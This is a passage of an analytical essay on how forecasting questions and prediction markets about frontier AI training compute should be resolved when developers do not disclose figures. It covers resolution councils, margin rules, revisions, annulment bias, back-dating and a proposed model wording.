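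A poll is quick and easy to run, but the rules don't stop people who hold shares in the market from voting. Following Epoch AI's latest method keeps the market up to date, but traders then also have to predict changes in the method. If Epoch AI began to count synthetic data, for example, the answer could move to a higher option.

In November 2025 the question's creator provisionally chose Claude Opus 4.5 as the first ASL-3 model and then had to wait for a compute figure. Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards in May, and Epoch AI has a rough compute estimate for that model. The choice of system can therefore determine whether a usable figure exists.

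In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a panel of experts was to answer a question about AI compute spending if no authoritative source had the figure. The question, covered in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, asked about compute spending in the largest AI experiment by 2024, 2030 and 2050. The tournament brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

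Some participants argued for low forecasts partly because the most expensive experiments might stay secret. A panel can estimate a cost that a developer hasn't disclosed, but not the cost of an experiment it has never heard of. These participants may therefore have been sensibly forecasting the panel's answer, even though the question didn't require an experiment to be public.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned a list of AI questions. Several of them resolve to the opinion of a "resolution council" instead of the true value, including one on the council's best estimate of the FLOP in the largest training run. This guarantees an answer, but the compilers doubted that a council would help with one of the harder questions, on extinction risk, because its members wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters. This doubt is less serious for compute, since a council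 that meets two years after a forecast may have hardware reports that nobody had when the forecast was made.

An earlier project, the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, planned for such a body to have at least five members with a technical background in AI, from a range of organisations and research fields. They would decide ordinary yes-or-no questions by majority vote, without having to give reasons. They would spend about an hour evaluating each batch of questions and two hours settling the answers, plus some overhead. That is probably enough time to weigh up existing estimates, but not to produce a new one for a model whose developer has disclosed almost nothing. Metaculus, where only administrators can resolve questions, allows even less time. Under its guidelines, it rejects any question likely to take them more than about 15 minutes, unless they consider it important enough.

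Majority voting also discards information about how confident members are. Suppose three of five members put the probability that a model passed the threshold at 55%, and the other two put it at 10%. The council votes yes by three to two, although the average probability is only 37%. Asking members for probabilities and written reasons would show how weak the support for that result is.

Language models might do some of this work more cheaply. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes forecasting questions and later resolves them, with about 95% accuracy. Compute questions with missing figures are probably harder than average, because a search can't find a number nobody has published.

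### A fixed rule or the resolver's judgment

Under RAND's rules, if the developer gives no figure, the administrators compare Epoch AI's central estimate with the threshold, regardless of the estimate's confidence grade. The alternative is to let a resolver decide whether all the evidence together makes "yes" likely enough to resolve the question that way.

The essay *Systematizing Epistemics* compares this choice to one in accounting, where American standards rely more on detailed rules and international standards more on principles. It says people prefer rules because they may not trust whoever makes the decision and because they want to predict the outcome. Principles require more trust but work better when something happens that nobody foresaw. For forecasting, the essay suggests that "the best published estimate" may hold up better than "the number published by source X", because source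 X can close or a better source can appear, although applying the broader wording may require an arbiter.

The mechanical rule can resolve a question as yes on the basis of a rough estimate. A Speculative estimate of 1.1 × 10^27 settles RAND's question, although there is a 48% chance that the model is below the threshold. But a resolver who used judgment would often give the same answer. If an estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, any estimate above the threshold makes yes more likely than no, however rough it is. For a single model, the two approaches disagree only if the resolver has evidence that Epoch AI didn't use, or requires a higher probability than "more likely than not".

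They can also disagree when there are several candidates:

| Epoch AI's estimates | Mechanical rule | Chance that yes is true | Judgment: more likely than not | Judgment: 95% sure either way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One Speculative, 1.1 × 10^27 | Yes | 52% | Yes | Unsettled |
| One Speculative, 9 × 10^26 | No | 48% | No | Unsettled |
| Three Likely, 7 × 10^26 each | No | 78% | Yes | Unsettled |
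| One Confident, 3 × 10^27 | Yes | 95% | Yes | Yes |

Three models estimated at 7 × 10^26 each have a 40% chance of being above the threshold. If their errors are independent, there is a 78% chance that at least one is, so the mechanical rule gives the less likely answer. But if the three estimates share most of their errors, the combined chance falls towards 40% and the judgment changes to no. Forecasters can look up the three estimates, but they can't easily find out what a panel will assume about the errors.

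The best argument for the mechanical rule is that forecasters may stay away if an arbiter's decision is hard to predict. In *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, Gil (2021) says this happens with cautious forecasters and with those more interested in the subject than in the arbiter. Others may fear that the arbiter has money on the outcome. In the comments on *Systematizing Epistemics*, one reader reports losing confidence in the betting platform Polymarket after it, in the reader's view, changed the criteria for a US election market.

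Defenders of judgment can reply that a mechanical rule also makes people forecast a resolver, in this case Epoch AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that a model passed 10^27. They expect Epoch AI's estimate to be above the threshold 80% of the time if the model did pass it, and 20% of the time if it didn't. Their forecast should then be

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, or 56%.

The calculation is the same for a panel, but Epoch AI has published its method and hundreds of past estimates, so forecasters can make an informed guess about the 80% and the 20%. A panel that meets once has no record to study, though it could publish its standard of proof and a few worked examples beforehand. Gil adds that the drawbacks of an arbiter are significant only when the decision is unpredictable.

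Mechanical rules can also produce results that look absurd. Gil gives the example of a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched the missile, but the contract required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it on national security grounds, so the contract resolved no. A compute question could fail in the same way if a developer published its chip count, training time and utilization, from which anyone could calculate 2 × 10^27 FLOP, but the database named in the question had no entry for the model.

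A reply to the post *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* says that Metaculus sometimes resolves a question differently from its fairly clear answer because of what most people agree is a technicality. It also warns that demanding Metaculus' level of precision everywhere would discourage many people from writing questions. The compromise in the discussion of *Systematizing Epistemics* is to follow the wording when it is clear and the author's intent when it is ambiguous. As a commenter there points out, people disagree about which wording is clear.

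For compute, the margin rule is a more objective dividing line. The resolver can mechanically apply any estimate that passes it, and use judgment for close cases and most "no" answers.

### First estimates, later revisions and developers' claims

Manifold's ASL-3 and GPT-5 markets both use the first credible estimate. This rule lets them resolve quickly, and traders know that later revisions won't change the result. But early estimates usually rest on the least evidence. Under such a rule, Metaculus' Avogadro question could have resolved as a yes in January 2019 based on the forum estimate of 28,000 petaflop/s-days for AlphaStar, if the resolver had found it credible. By the time Metaculus resolved the question in February 2020, DeepMind's October 2019 paper had made a much lower figure more plausible.

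The rule also gives power to whoever publishes first, who could be a trader with money on the outcome. Using the latest estimate avoids this problem but requires a cut-off date, because the estimate could always be revised again.

RAND's rules don't specify whether the first or the latest estimate counts, and in practice they favour a yes. The administrators can resolve yes on any day when Epoch AI's entry is at or above 10^27, but they can't resolve no until the deadline has passed. If Epoch AI entered 1.1 × 10^27 in February 2027 and corrected it to 8 × 10^26 in March, the result would depend on whether an administrator had resolved the question before the correction.

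If a figure is revised after the question has resolved, reopening the question would correct the record, but forecasters could never treat a score as final, and a market would have to take back money that people may have spent. Leaving the answer unchanged would reward forecasters who were wrong. The best compromise seems to be a short period for objections, then a final answer, with a note added if the figure later changes. Researchers who use old questions to measure forecasting skill could then exclude that one. The resolver should also save a copy of the database entry so that others can check what it showed at the time.

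Developers' statements need their own rules because many don't give a specific amount of compute. Inflection said its model used 40% of GPT-4's training compute, which can be converted to FLOP only with someone else's rough estimate for GPT-4. A statement of "more than 10^26 FLOP" gives a useful lower limit but doesn't show whether the model reached 10^27. A resolver who ranks all such statements above Epoch AI's estimates may replace a careful estimate with a vague remark.

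Developers may also have reasons to report a figure that is too low or too high. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks", as Epoch AI notes, so a developer just above that level has a reason to count conservatively. A developer near 10^27 is already a hundred times over the threshold and has no such reason, but being first to reach a round number would be good publicity. Prediction markets also give people a financial reason to influence the figure. Gil recounts a Polymarket question on how often the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week, which was measured by the change in his total number of tweets. Someone tipped him a couple of hundred dollars during a live stream and offered more if he deleted some tweets. He did, and several people made over $10,000. An employee who can time or word a compute announcement has similar control over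 how a question resolves.

A sensible safeguard is to accept a developer's figure only if it is clear what it includes, and to ask for a second opinion if it differs from an outside estimate by more than a set factor. Some disagreement is normal, so that factor shouldn't be too small. A factor of three would match Epoch AI's Confident grade.

### Relying on one organisation

RAND and both Manifold markets rely on Epoch AI's figures or its method. If Epoch AI misjudged one model's hardware, the mistake could affect all three, so their agreement would not be evidence that the answer was right. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* defines a leading lab as one that has trained a model within a factor of 100 of the largest run in the past two years, but acknowledges that the data needed to apply this definition might not be available in future.

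Epoch AI also needs money to continue, and was seeking $3 million according to its *Epoch impact report 2025*. Google DeepMind, whose models Epoch AI assesses, commissioned Epoch AI's report *AI in 2030*, which carries a notice that the views are its authors' own. None of this suggests that the estimates are biased, but someone writing a question that runs for several years should not assume that its main source will still be publishing, or will have the same funders, at the end.

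A government can be an even less dependable source. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would find, before 2026, that a model had used at least 10^26 FLOP. The community put the chance at 90%, but Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, probably because President Trump that day revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. The following month xAI released Grok-3, and both of Epoch AI's figures for it are well above 10^26 FLOP. The forecasters were apparently right about compute, but the question required an official finding, which had become unlikely.

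Naming a second source helps only if it is independent of the first. Many articles about training compute quote Epoch AI, so a backup source should make its own estimate and explain its method.

### Model wording

The following wording is our own synthesis, not a rule used by any platform. It assumes a threshold of 10^27 FLOP. Before forecasting opens, the question's author sets the deadline and a later decision date.

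*Will any organisation announce, after this question opens and before the deadline, an AI system with training compute of at least 10^27 FLOP?*

1. Training compute covers the system's pre-training and post-training, including the original training of any model that the developer trained further. It excludes trial runs, architecture search, reward models and the compute other models used to write or filter training data. A multiplication and an addition count as two FLOP, whatever the number format.
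2. The date of the first public announcement decides whether a system is in time. Evidence about its compute may appear later, up to the decision date.
3. A developer's statement ranks first if it gives a number or range and makes clear that it covers the operations in rule 1. "More than X" establishes only that compute exceeds X. A multiple of another system's compute counts only if that system's developer has published a figure. If Epoch AI's estimate differs from the developer's figure by more than a factor of three, the panel in rule 5 decides.
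4. If there is no such statement, the resolver uses Epoch AI's central estimate as it stands on the decision date. The question resolves yes if the estimate for any one system is at least 3 times the threshold with a Confident grade, 10 times with a Likely grade or 31 times with a Speculative grade.
5. In every other case, three people with experience of estimating compute decide. They must have no stake in the question, no job at Epoch AI or the developers concerned, and no knowledge of the current forecast. Each gives a probability that at least one system qualifies, taking into account systems without a figure, and publishes the reasons. The question resolves yes if the average is above 50% and no otherwise. A platform that allows partial resolution uses the average itself.
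6. If Epoch AI has stopped publishing estimates, or has none for an important candidate, the panel uses any public evidence, giving more weight to estimates that show their working.
7. The resolver saves a copy of every source used. Anyone may report a copying or unit error within 14 days of resolution. After that the answer is final, and the resolver adds a note if a figure later changes.
8. New evidence about systems announced before the question opened does not change the answer or void the question.

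## Waiting for more information, and closing a question without an answer

A resolver can keep a question open past its deadline to look for better evidence about systems announced before the deadline. This makes sense if the margin is too small for the current estimate to settle the question and a better estimate is likely to arrive. If no better estimate is coming, waiting only delays the same unreliable answer.

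Suppose the threshold is 10^27 FLOP and the only candidate has a Likely estimate of 9 × 10^26. An immediate "no" has a 47% chance of being wrong. If an independent Confident estimate arrives later and the resolver combines the two, that chance falls to about 14% on average. If such an estimate has an even chance of arriving during the wait, waiting lowers the chance of a wrong answer to about 30%. If it has a one-in-ten chance of arriving, waiting lowers it only to 44%, which hardly justifies making forecasters wait another year.

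### How long better evidence takes

A participant in the 2019 workshop thought developers revealed most experiments one to three years late. Some evidence now arrives much sooner. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, on 3 September 2026, and the press reported the number of chips within a week. The table compares this case with two older ones.

| New evidence | System | Time after the announcement |
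| --- | --- | --- |
| Press report of the number and type of chips | GPT-6 Astra | 6 days |
| Press report of the training time | GPT-6 Astra | 10 days |
| Published third-party estimate | GPT-6 Astra | 6 weeks |
| Resolution of a Metaculus question on the system's compute | GPT-4 | 7 months |
| Later paper with hardware details | AlphaStar | 9 months |
| Developer's own compute figure | GPT-4 | None after three and a half years |

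These few cases don't establish a typical delay, but they suggest that useful evidence tends to arrive within the first year. That evidence may still not settle the question. For example, AlphaStar's paper described a later version of the system, so the compute behind the January version remained uncertain.

Disclosure laws don't help much, because the figures mostly go to regulators. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training compute and give that documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. A developer whose model reaches 10^25 FLOP must also notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list doesn't have to include compute figures. Developers must also publish a summary, but it covers their training data rather than compute.

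In the United States, Biden's revoked executive order required companies to report only to the government. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report on each new frontier model, but the report needn't give the model's training compute. The report may help with a question about 10^26 FLOP, but it can't show whether a model reached 10^27 FLOP.

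### GPT-6 Astra and the largest known run

On 22 September 2026, nearly three weeks after OpenAI released Astra, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. According to Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un'intelligenza artificiale?* (2026), a graphic the New York Times published on 15 October uses Epoch AI's estimates and puts Astra at almost 10^27 operations, more than 50 million times as many as GPT-1.

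Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the newspaper's figure for GPT-1 as 18 quintillion, or 1.8 × 10^19. Multiplying that by 50 million gives 9 × 10^26, so the estimate for Astra seems to be between 9 × 10^26 and 10^27.

Astra has therefore replaced Grok 4 as the largest known run on the best available estimates. Grok 4 may still have used more compute, and the chance that it did is 38% if both estimates are Likely and their errors are independent. Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* mentions suggestions that xAI had already completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, but calls the claim dubious because other estimates were closer to 10^26.

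The hardware reports on Astra allow a rough check. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports that OpenAI trained the model on 100,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) adds that training took 90 to 120 days, without giving a source for the duration. The B200, one of the Blackwell chips, has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If OpenAI used that chip and that number format, the totals in FLOP are:

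| Utilization | 90 days | 120 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 5.2 × 10^26 | 7.0 × 10^26 |
| 40% | 7.0 × 10^26 | 9.3 × 10^26 |
| 50% | 8.7 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^27 |

The published estimate fits near the top of this range. But if OpenAI did most of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is twice as high, every total in the table doubles and all six are above 10^27. The 90 to 120 days also may not cover all of training. OpenAI credits both pre-training and reinforcement learning in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and the reported duration might refer to only one.

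Infobae also estimates an operating cost of $500 million to $1 billion by multiplying the same chips and days by $2.50 to $3.50 an hour. The cost therefore doesn't provide a second way to work out the compute, since dividing it by the hourly price would only return the same chip-hours.

A resolver can't check Astra's training compute by counting operations either, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's size, according to the AI testing company Artificial Analysis. The most useful new evidence would be the number format and a reliable training time.

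A newer model could settle a question about the compute record without any of this. According to the newsletter writer thezvi in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November. If OpenAI made it by training GPT-6 Astra further, the original compute counts towards the new model's total. From a starting total of 9 × 10^26, about 11% more compute would be enough to reach 10^27. It is unclear whether OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra further or trained a new model from scratch.

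Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is another candidate. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. That is a reason to look for a compute estimate, but a high score may come from better methods as well as a larger training run. Neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra appears to have a public compute estimate yet.

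### Why "no" takes longer than "yes"

As with growth in the compute record, one reliable figure can be enough to resolve a question "yes", but resolving it "no" requires showing that every model without a figure fell short. Suppose ten such models each have an independent 5% chance of having reached 10^27 FLOP. The chance that none did is only about 60%. To be 95% sure of a "no", the resolver would need enough evidence to lower each model's chance to about 0.5%.

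The resolver could try to show that a developer didn't have enough chips, but this no longer works for the largest companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. An H100 can perform about 989 × 10^12 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilization, a run of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days needs about 325,000 H100s.

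| Developer | Capacity, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share needed for 10^27 FLOP in 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | 19% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | 21% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | 27% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | 33% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | 53% |

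Each of these developers had enough capacity for such a run, even at the bottom of its interval, but that doesn't make one likely. OpenAI used only about half of its 2025 compute for research and training, so a run using 19% of the total would take nearly two-fifths of its research and training compute. Epoch AI also found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final runs. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer in 2025 that it would be "pretty irresponsible" to tie up half of a company's chips for three months, and that he didn't expect a pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

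Such arguments get weaker as data centers grow. A run of 10^27 FLOP uses about 48 times as much compute as GPT-4's did. In December 2025, Lee estimated that the largest data center could complete more than 20 GPT-4-sized runs a month, so a 10^27 FLOP run would have taken at most two and a half months there. Lee expected that a Microsoft site in Wisconsin could complete over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027, which would cut the time to about a week.

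The five developers aren't the only possible candidates either. Epoch AI estimates that together they probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest is presumably spread among companies with no plans for a record run, but a resolver who checks only the five developers can't rule out a record run elsewhere.

A database with no entry above the threshold is weak evidence for a "no". Epoch AI's counts of models above various thresholds include only notable, publicly announced models whose training compute it can estimate. It says that for thresholds well below the frontier, the number of published models could easily be four times as high as its projections. The gap is probably smaller near the frontier, since the largest models attract more attention.

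A question is easier to resolve "no" if it covers only announced systems, because the resolver can at least list the candidates. If secret runs also count, the resolver would have to rule out models that nobody outside the developer knows about, and no reasonable waiting period would be long enough for that.

### Back-dating a late "yes"

If the evidence for a "yes" arrives months after a model's release, people may have kept forecasting during those months, some of them by judging reports about a model that already existed. The RAND Forecasting Initiative avoids scoring those later forecasts by back-dating, which means resolving its question as of the publication date.

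A small example shows how much this can matter. It uses the Brier score, which Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes as the squared error of a probability forecast, so lower scores are better. Suppose a developer publishes a qualifying model on day 40 and a compute estimate follows on day 200. Ana forecasts 70% throughout. Ben forecasts 40% until the release, then reads the hardware reports the next day and changes to 98%. The table gives the squared error of their forecasts for "yes", averaged over the days that count.

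| Forecaster | Days 1 to 40 | Days 41 to 200 | Average over 200 days | Average after back-dating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 70% | 70% | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Ben | 40% | 98% | 0.072 | 0.360 |

Without back-dating, Ben wins because he was right for the 160 days after the event. With back-dating, only the first 40 days count, and Ana wins because she gave the higher probability before the event.

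Metaculus also averages scores over a question's lifetime, according to its *Scores FAQ*. The Peer score compares each prediction with everyone else's on the same question, so Ben's late certainty would lower Ana's score as well as raise his own.

Back-dating gives Ben no credit for interpreting hardware reports, which takes skill. A platform that values this skill could open a separate question about the eventual estimate as soon as the model comes out. Back-dating also doesn't remove the advantage of employees who knew the training compute before publication.

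A "no" resolution has no matching remedy, because no event on a particular day proves it. Forecasting should therefore end on the deadline, even if the resolver keeps looking for evidence afterwards. Back-dating is also harder for prediction markets, because cancelling the trades made after the release would mean taking money back from some traders.

### The GPT-5 parameter market

Manifold's *Will GPT-5 have over 1 trillion parameters?* is about a model's size rather than its compute, but the missing information is similar. Its creator, Mira, accepts confirmation only from an official source, such as OpenAI, Microsoft, their current or former executives, or employees who worked directly on the model. A journalist can pass on information from one of these sources, but even a good outside estimate doesn't count.

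OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. If no official information comes out, Mira plans to leave the market open until 2030, because OpenAI had declined to share GPT-4's architectural details and the facts about GPT-5 might also take years to emerge.

The price on Manifold was 87% in June 2025, before the release, and 93% in May 2026, while the number of traders rose from 51 to 54. Traders apparently consider the answer fairly clear. One commenter, probably Mira, thinks yes is likely because developers have moved to large mixture-of-experts models. According to another comment, GPT-5 itself mistakenly resolved this market instead of a different one, and the market had to reopen.

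The argument for waiting is that a former employee may well mention the parameter count in 2028, and a true answer then would be more useful than a guess now. Waiting also seems to do little harm to accuracy. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no sign that scores depended on the time between a question's closing and its resolution.

But someone who traded in 2023 may have to wait seven years to find out whether they were right, far too late to improve their forecasting. Their stake is also locked up. A share bought at 93% in May 2026 pays 100% if the answer is yes, a gain of 7.5%, or about 1.6% a year if the payment comes at the end of 2030. A trader who is nearly certain of yes therefore has little reason to push the price closer to 100%, so it may stay too low for years.

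Mira answers that Manifold's loans, which let traders use locked play money elsewhere, make all markets lasting more than a month equivalent in this respect. This defence is reasonable on a site with such loans, though it doesn't address the late feedback. Without loans, the locked money would be a serious objection.

Mira also suggests that the market might resolve N/A and return the stakes if no information arrives. The 93% would then be the traders' probability that GPT-5 has over a trillion parameters, given that someone official reveals the number. Their probability without that condition could be higher or lower.

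A better design would have set an earlier date, perhaps a year after GPT-5's release, for accepting the best outside estimate. It would also have defined how to count the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model. Mira leaves that to whoever reports the number, so an official figure for the active parameters alone could resolve the market to "no" even if the full model has several trillion parameters.

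### How annulment changes the forecast

Metaculus has two ways to close a question without an answer. It resolves a question as ambiguous when the facts are too uncertain, for example because reports conflict or no available source has the information. It annuls a question when the facts are clear but the question no longer works, often because one of its assumptions turned out to be false. Forecasting stops in both cases, and nobody receives a score.

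A question about a model with no usable compute figure would therefore resolve as ambiguous. The question about a US government finding on 10^26 FLOP was a case for annulment, because the reporting rule it depended on probably no longer existed. The distinction helps readers see what went wrong but doesn't affect the scores, so "annulment" refers to both outcomes below.

Closing a question this way avoids a wrong answer, and it seems neutral because it treats every forecaster alike. The trouble is that questions with missing figures may not be typical of all questions. Suppose a forecaster asks whether various models passed a threshold, and 40% of them did. Developers disclose the compute of 30% of the models that passed and 80% of those that didn't, perhaps because companies with very large runs are more secretive. Out of 100 questions:

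| True answer | Figure disclosed | No figure | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| No | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

If the resolver annuls the 40 questions without a figure, 60 remain, and 12 of those resolve yes. The share of yes answers is therefore

(0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.60 = 20%.

A forecaster who correctly says 40% on every question will look badly biased, because only 20% of the scored questions resolve yes. Their average Brier score is 0.20, and it would improve to 0.16 if they said 20% instead. Forecasters therefore score better by reporting the probability of yes given that somebody discloses a figure. A reader who sees 20% on the platform may mistake it for the probability that the model passed the threshold, which is 40%.

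The bias can also go the other way. If developers like to announce that they have passed a round number, they might disclose 80% of the yes cases and 30% of the no cases. Yes answers would then make up 64% of resolved questions. Annulment avoids this kind of bias only if developers disclose yes and no cases at the same rate, and nobody can check that without the missing figures.

Asking forecasters to predict disclosure separately doesn't solve the problem. In the example, they would learn to give a 60% chance that a figure is disclosed and a 20% chance of yes if it is. The original 40% also depends on the undisclosed cases, where yes is true 70% of the time, and nobody tests forecasts about those cases if the resolver annuls them all.

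Researchers who study old forecasts face the same selection problem. Prieto's analysis covers the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Some of the other 42 may not have been due yet, because some of the tournament's questions looked more than six years ahead. He found that forecasters had overestimated progress in compute, but the compute questions were about measures such as chip performance per dollar and the total power of the world's top supercomputers. His finding is therefore only weak evidence about forecasts of training runs, for which missing figures are a much larger problem.

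Resolving a prediction market as N/A also takes profits away from traders who read the evidence correctly. One participant in Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* argues that when a trader demands N/A, the creator has a strong reason to refuse. This doesn't hold as a general rule, because traders may ask for N/A when a figure really is missing, as well as when they expect to lose and want their stake back.

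### A final date, a default answer or annulment

The question should state from the start what the resolver will do if a figure is missing. It can set a final date for a panel to decide from the best evidence available, give a default answer (usually no) that applies unless someone has shown otherwise, or say that the question will be annulled.

To compare them using the example of 100 questions, suppose a panel that has to decide on the final date gets 75% of the undisclosed cases right, slightly better than always saying yes.

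| Rule for a missing figure | Resolved yes | Resolved no | No answer | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panel decides on the final date | 36 | 64 | 0 | 10 |
| Default no | 12 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Default yes | 52 | 48 | 0 | 12 |
| Annulment | 12 | 48 | 40 | 0 |

A default "no" gives the worst results here, because most of the undisclosed models passed the threshold. However, it takes no effort to apply and leaves almost nothing to argue about. It works well if the question openly asks whether someone will publish evidence of a run above the threshold. The correct forecast for that question is 12%, and all 100 answers are right. It is a mistake to use the same rule when the title asks whether the run took place.

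A default "yes" does better in the example but would be hard to defend in practice. It would reward people for betting on large runs that nobody could document, and the resolver would have to know in advance that secrecy is more common above the threshold than below it.

Annulling a question cannot produce a wrong answer, so it appeals to platforms that care about their reputation for accuracy. It is the right choice when the question itself no longer works, for example because its wording gives two contradictory answers or an institution it depends on no longer exists. It is harder to justify when a figure is missing, because the question writer could have foreseen the need to estimate.

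A panel with a final date makes some mistakes and takes up experts' time, but it answers the question that forecasters thought they were answering. It can also avoid forcing a yes or no. In the Manifold discussion, one participant suggests resolving to a probability as a compromise. If a panel gave each of the 40 undisclosed cases a 70% chance of yes, the average resolution over all 100 questions would be

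0.12 × 1 + 0.48 × 0 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.40,

which matches the true share. Forecasters would then have no reason to move away from 40%. This depends on the panel's probabilities being accurate, and if it said 50% instead, the average would fall to 32%.

Nine months to a year after the deadline seems a sensible final date for closing compute questions. That would have been long enough for every piece of evidence in the table of delays to appear, except a figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI still hasn't published. A question with a deadline at the end of May 2027 would then close by the end of May 2028 at the latest. The resolver can close it earlier if an estimate passes the margin rule, or extend it once if a developer has promised a paper by a specific date.
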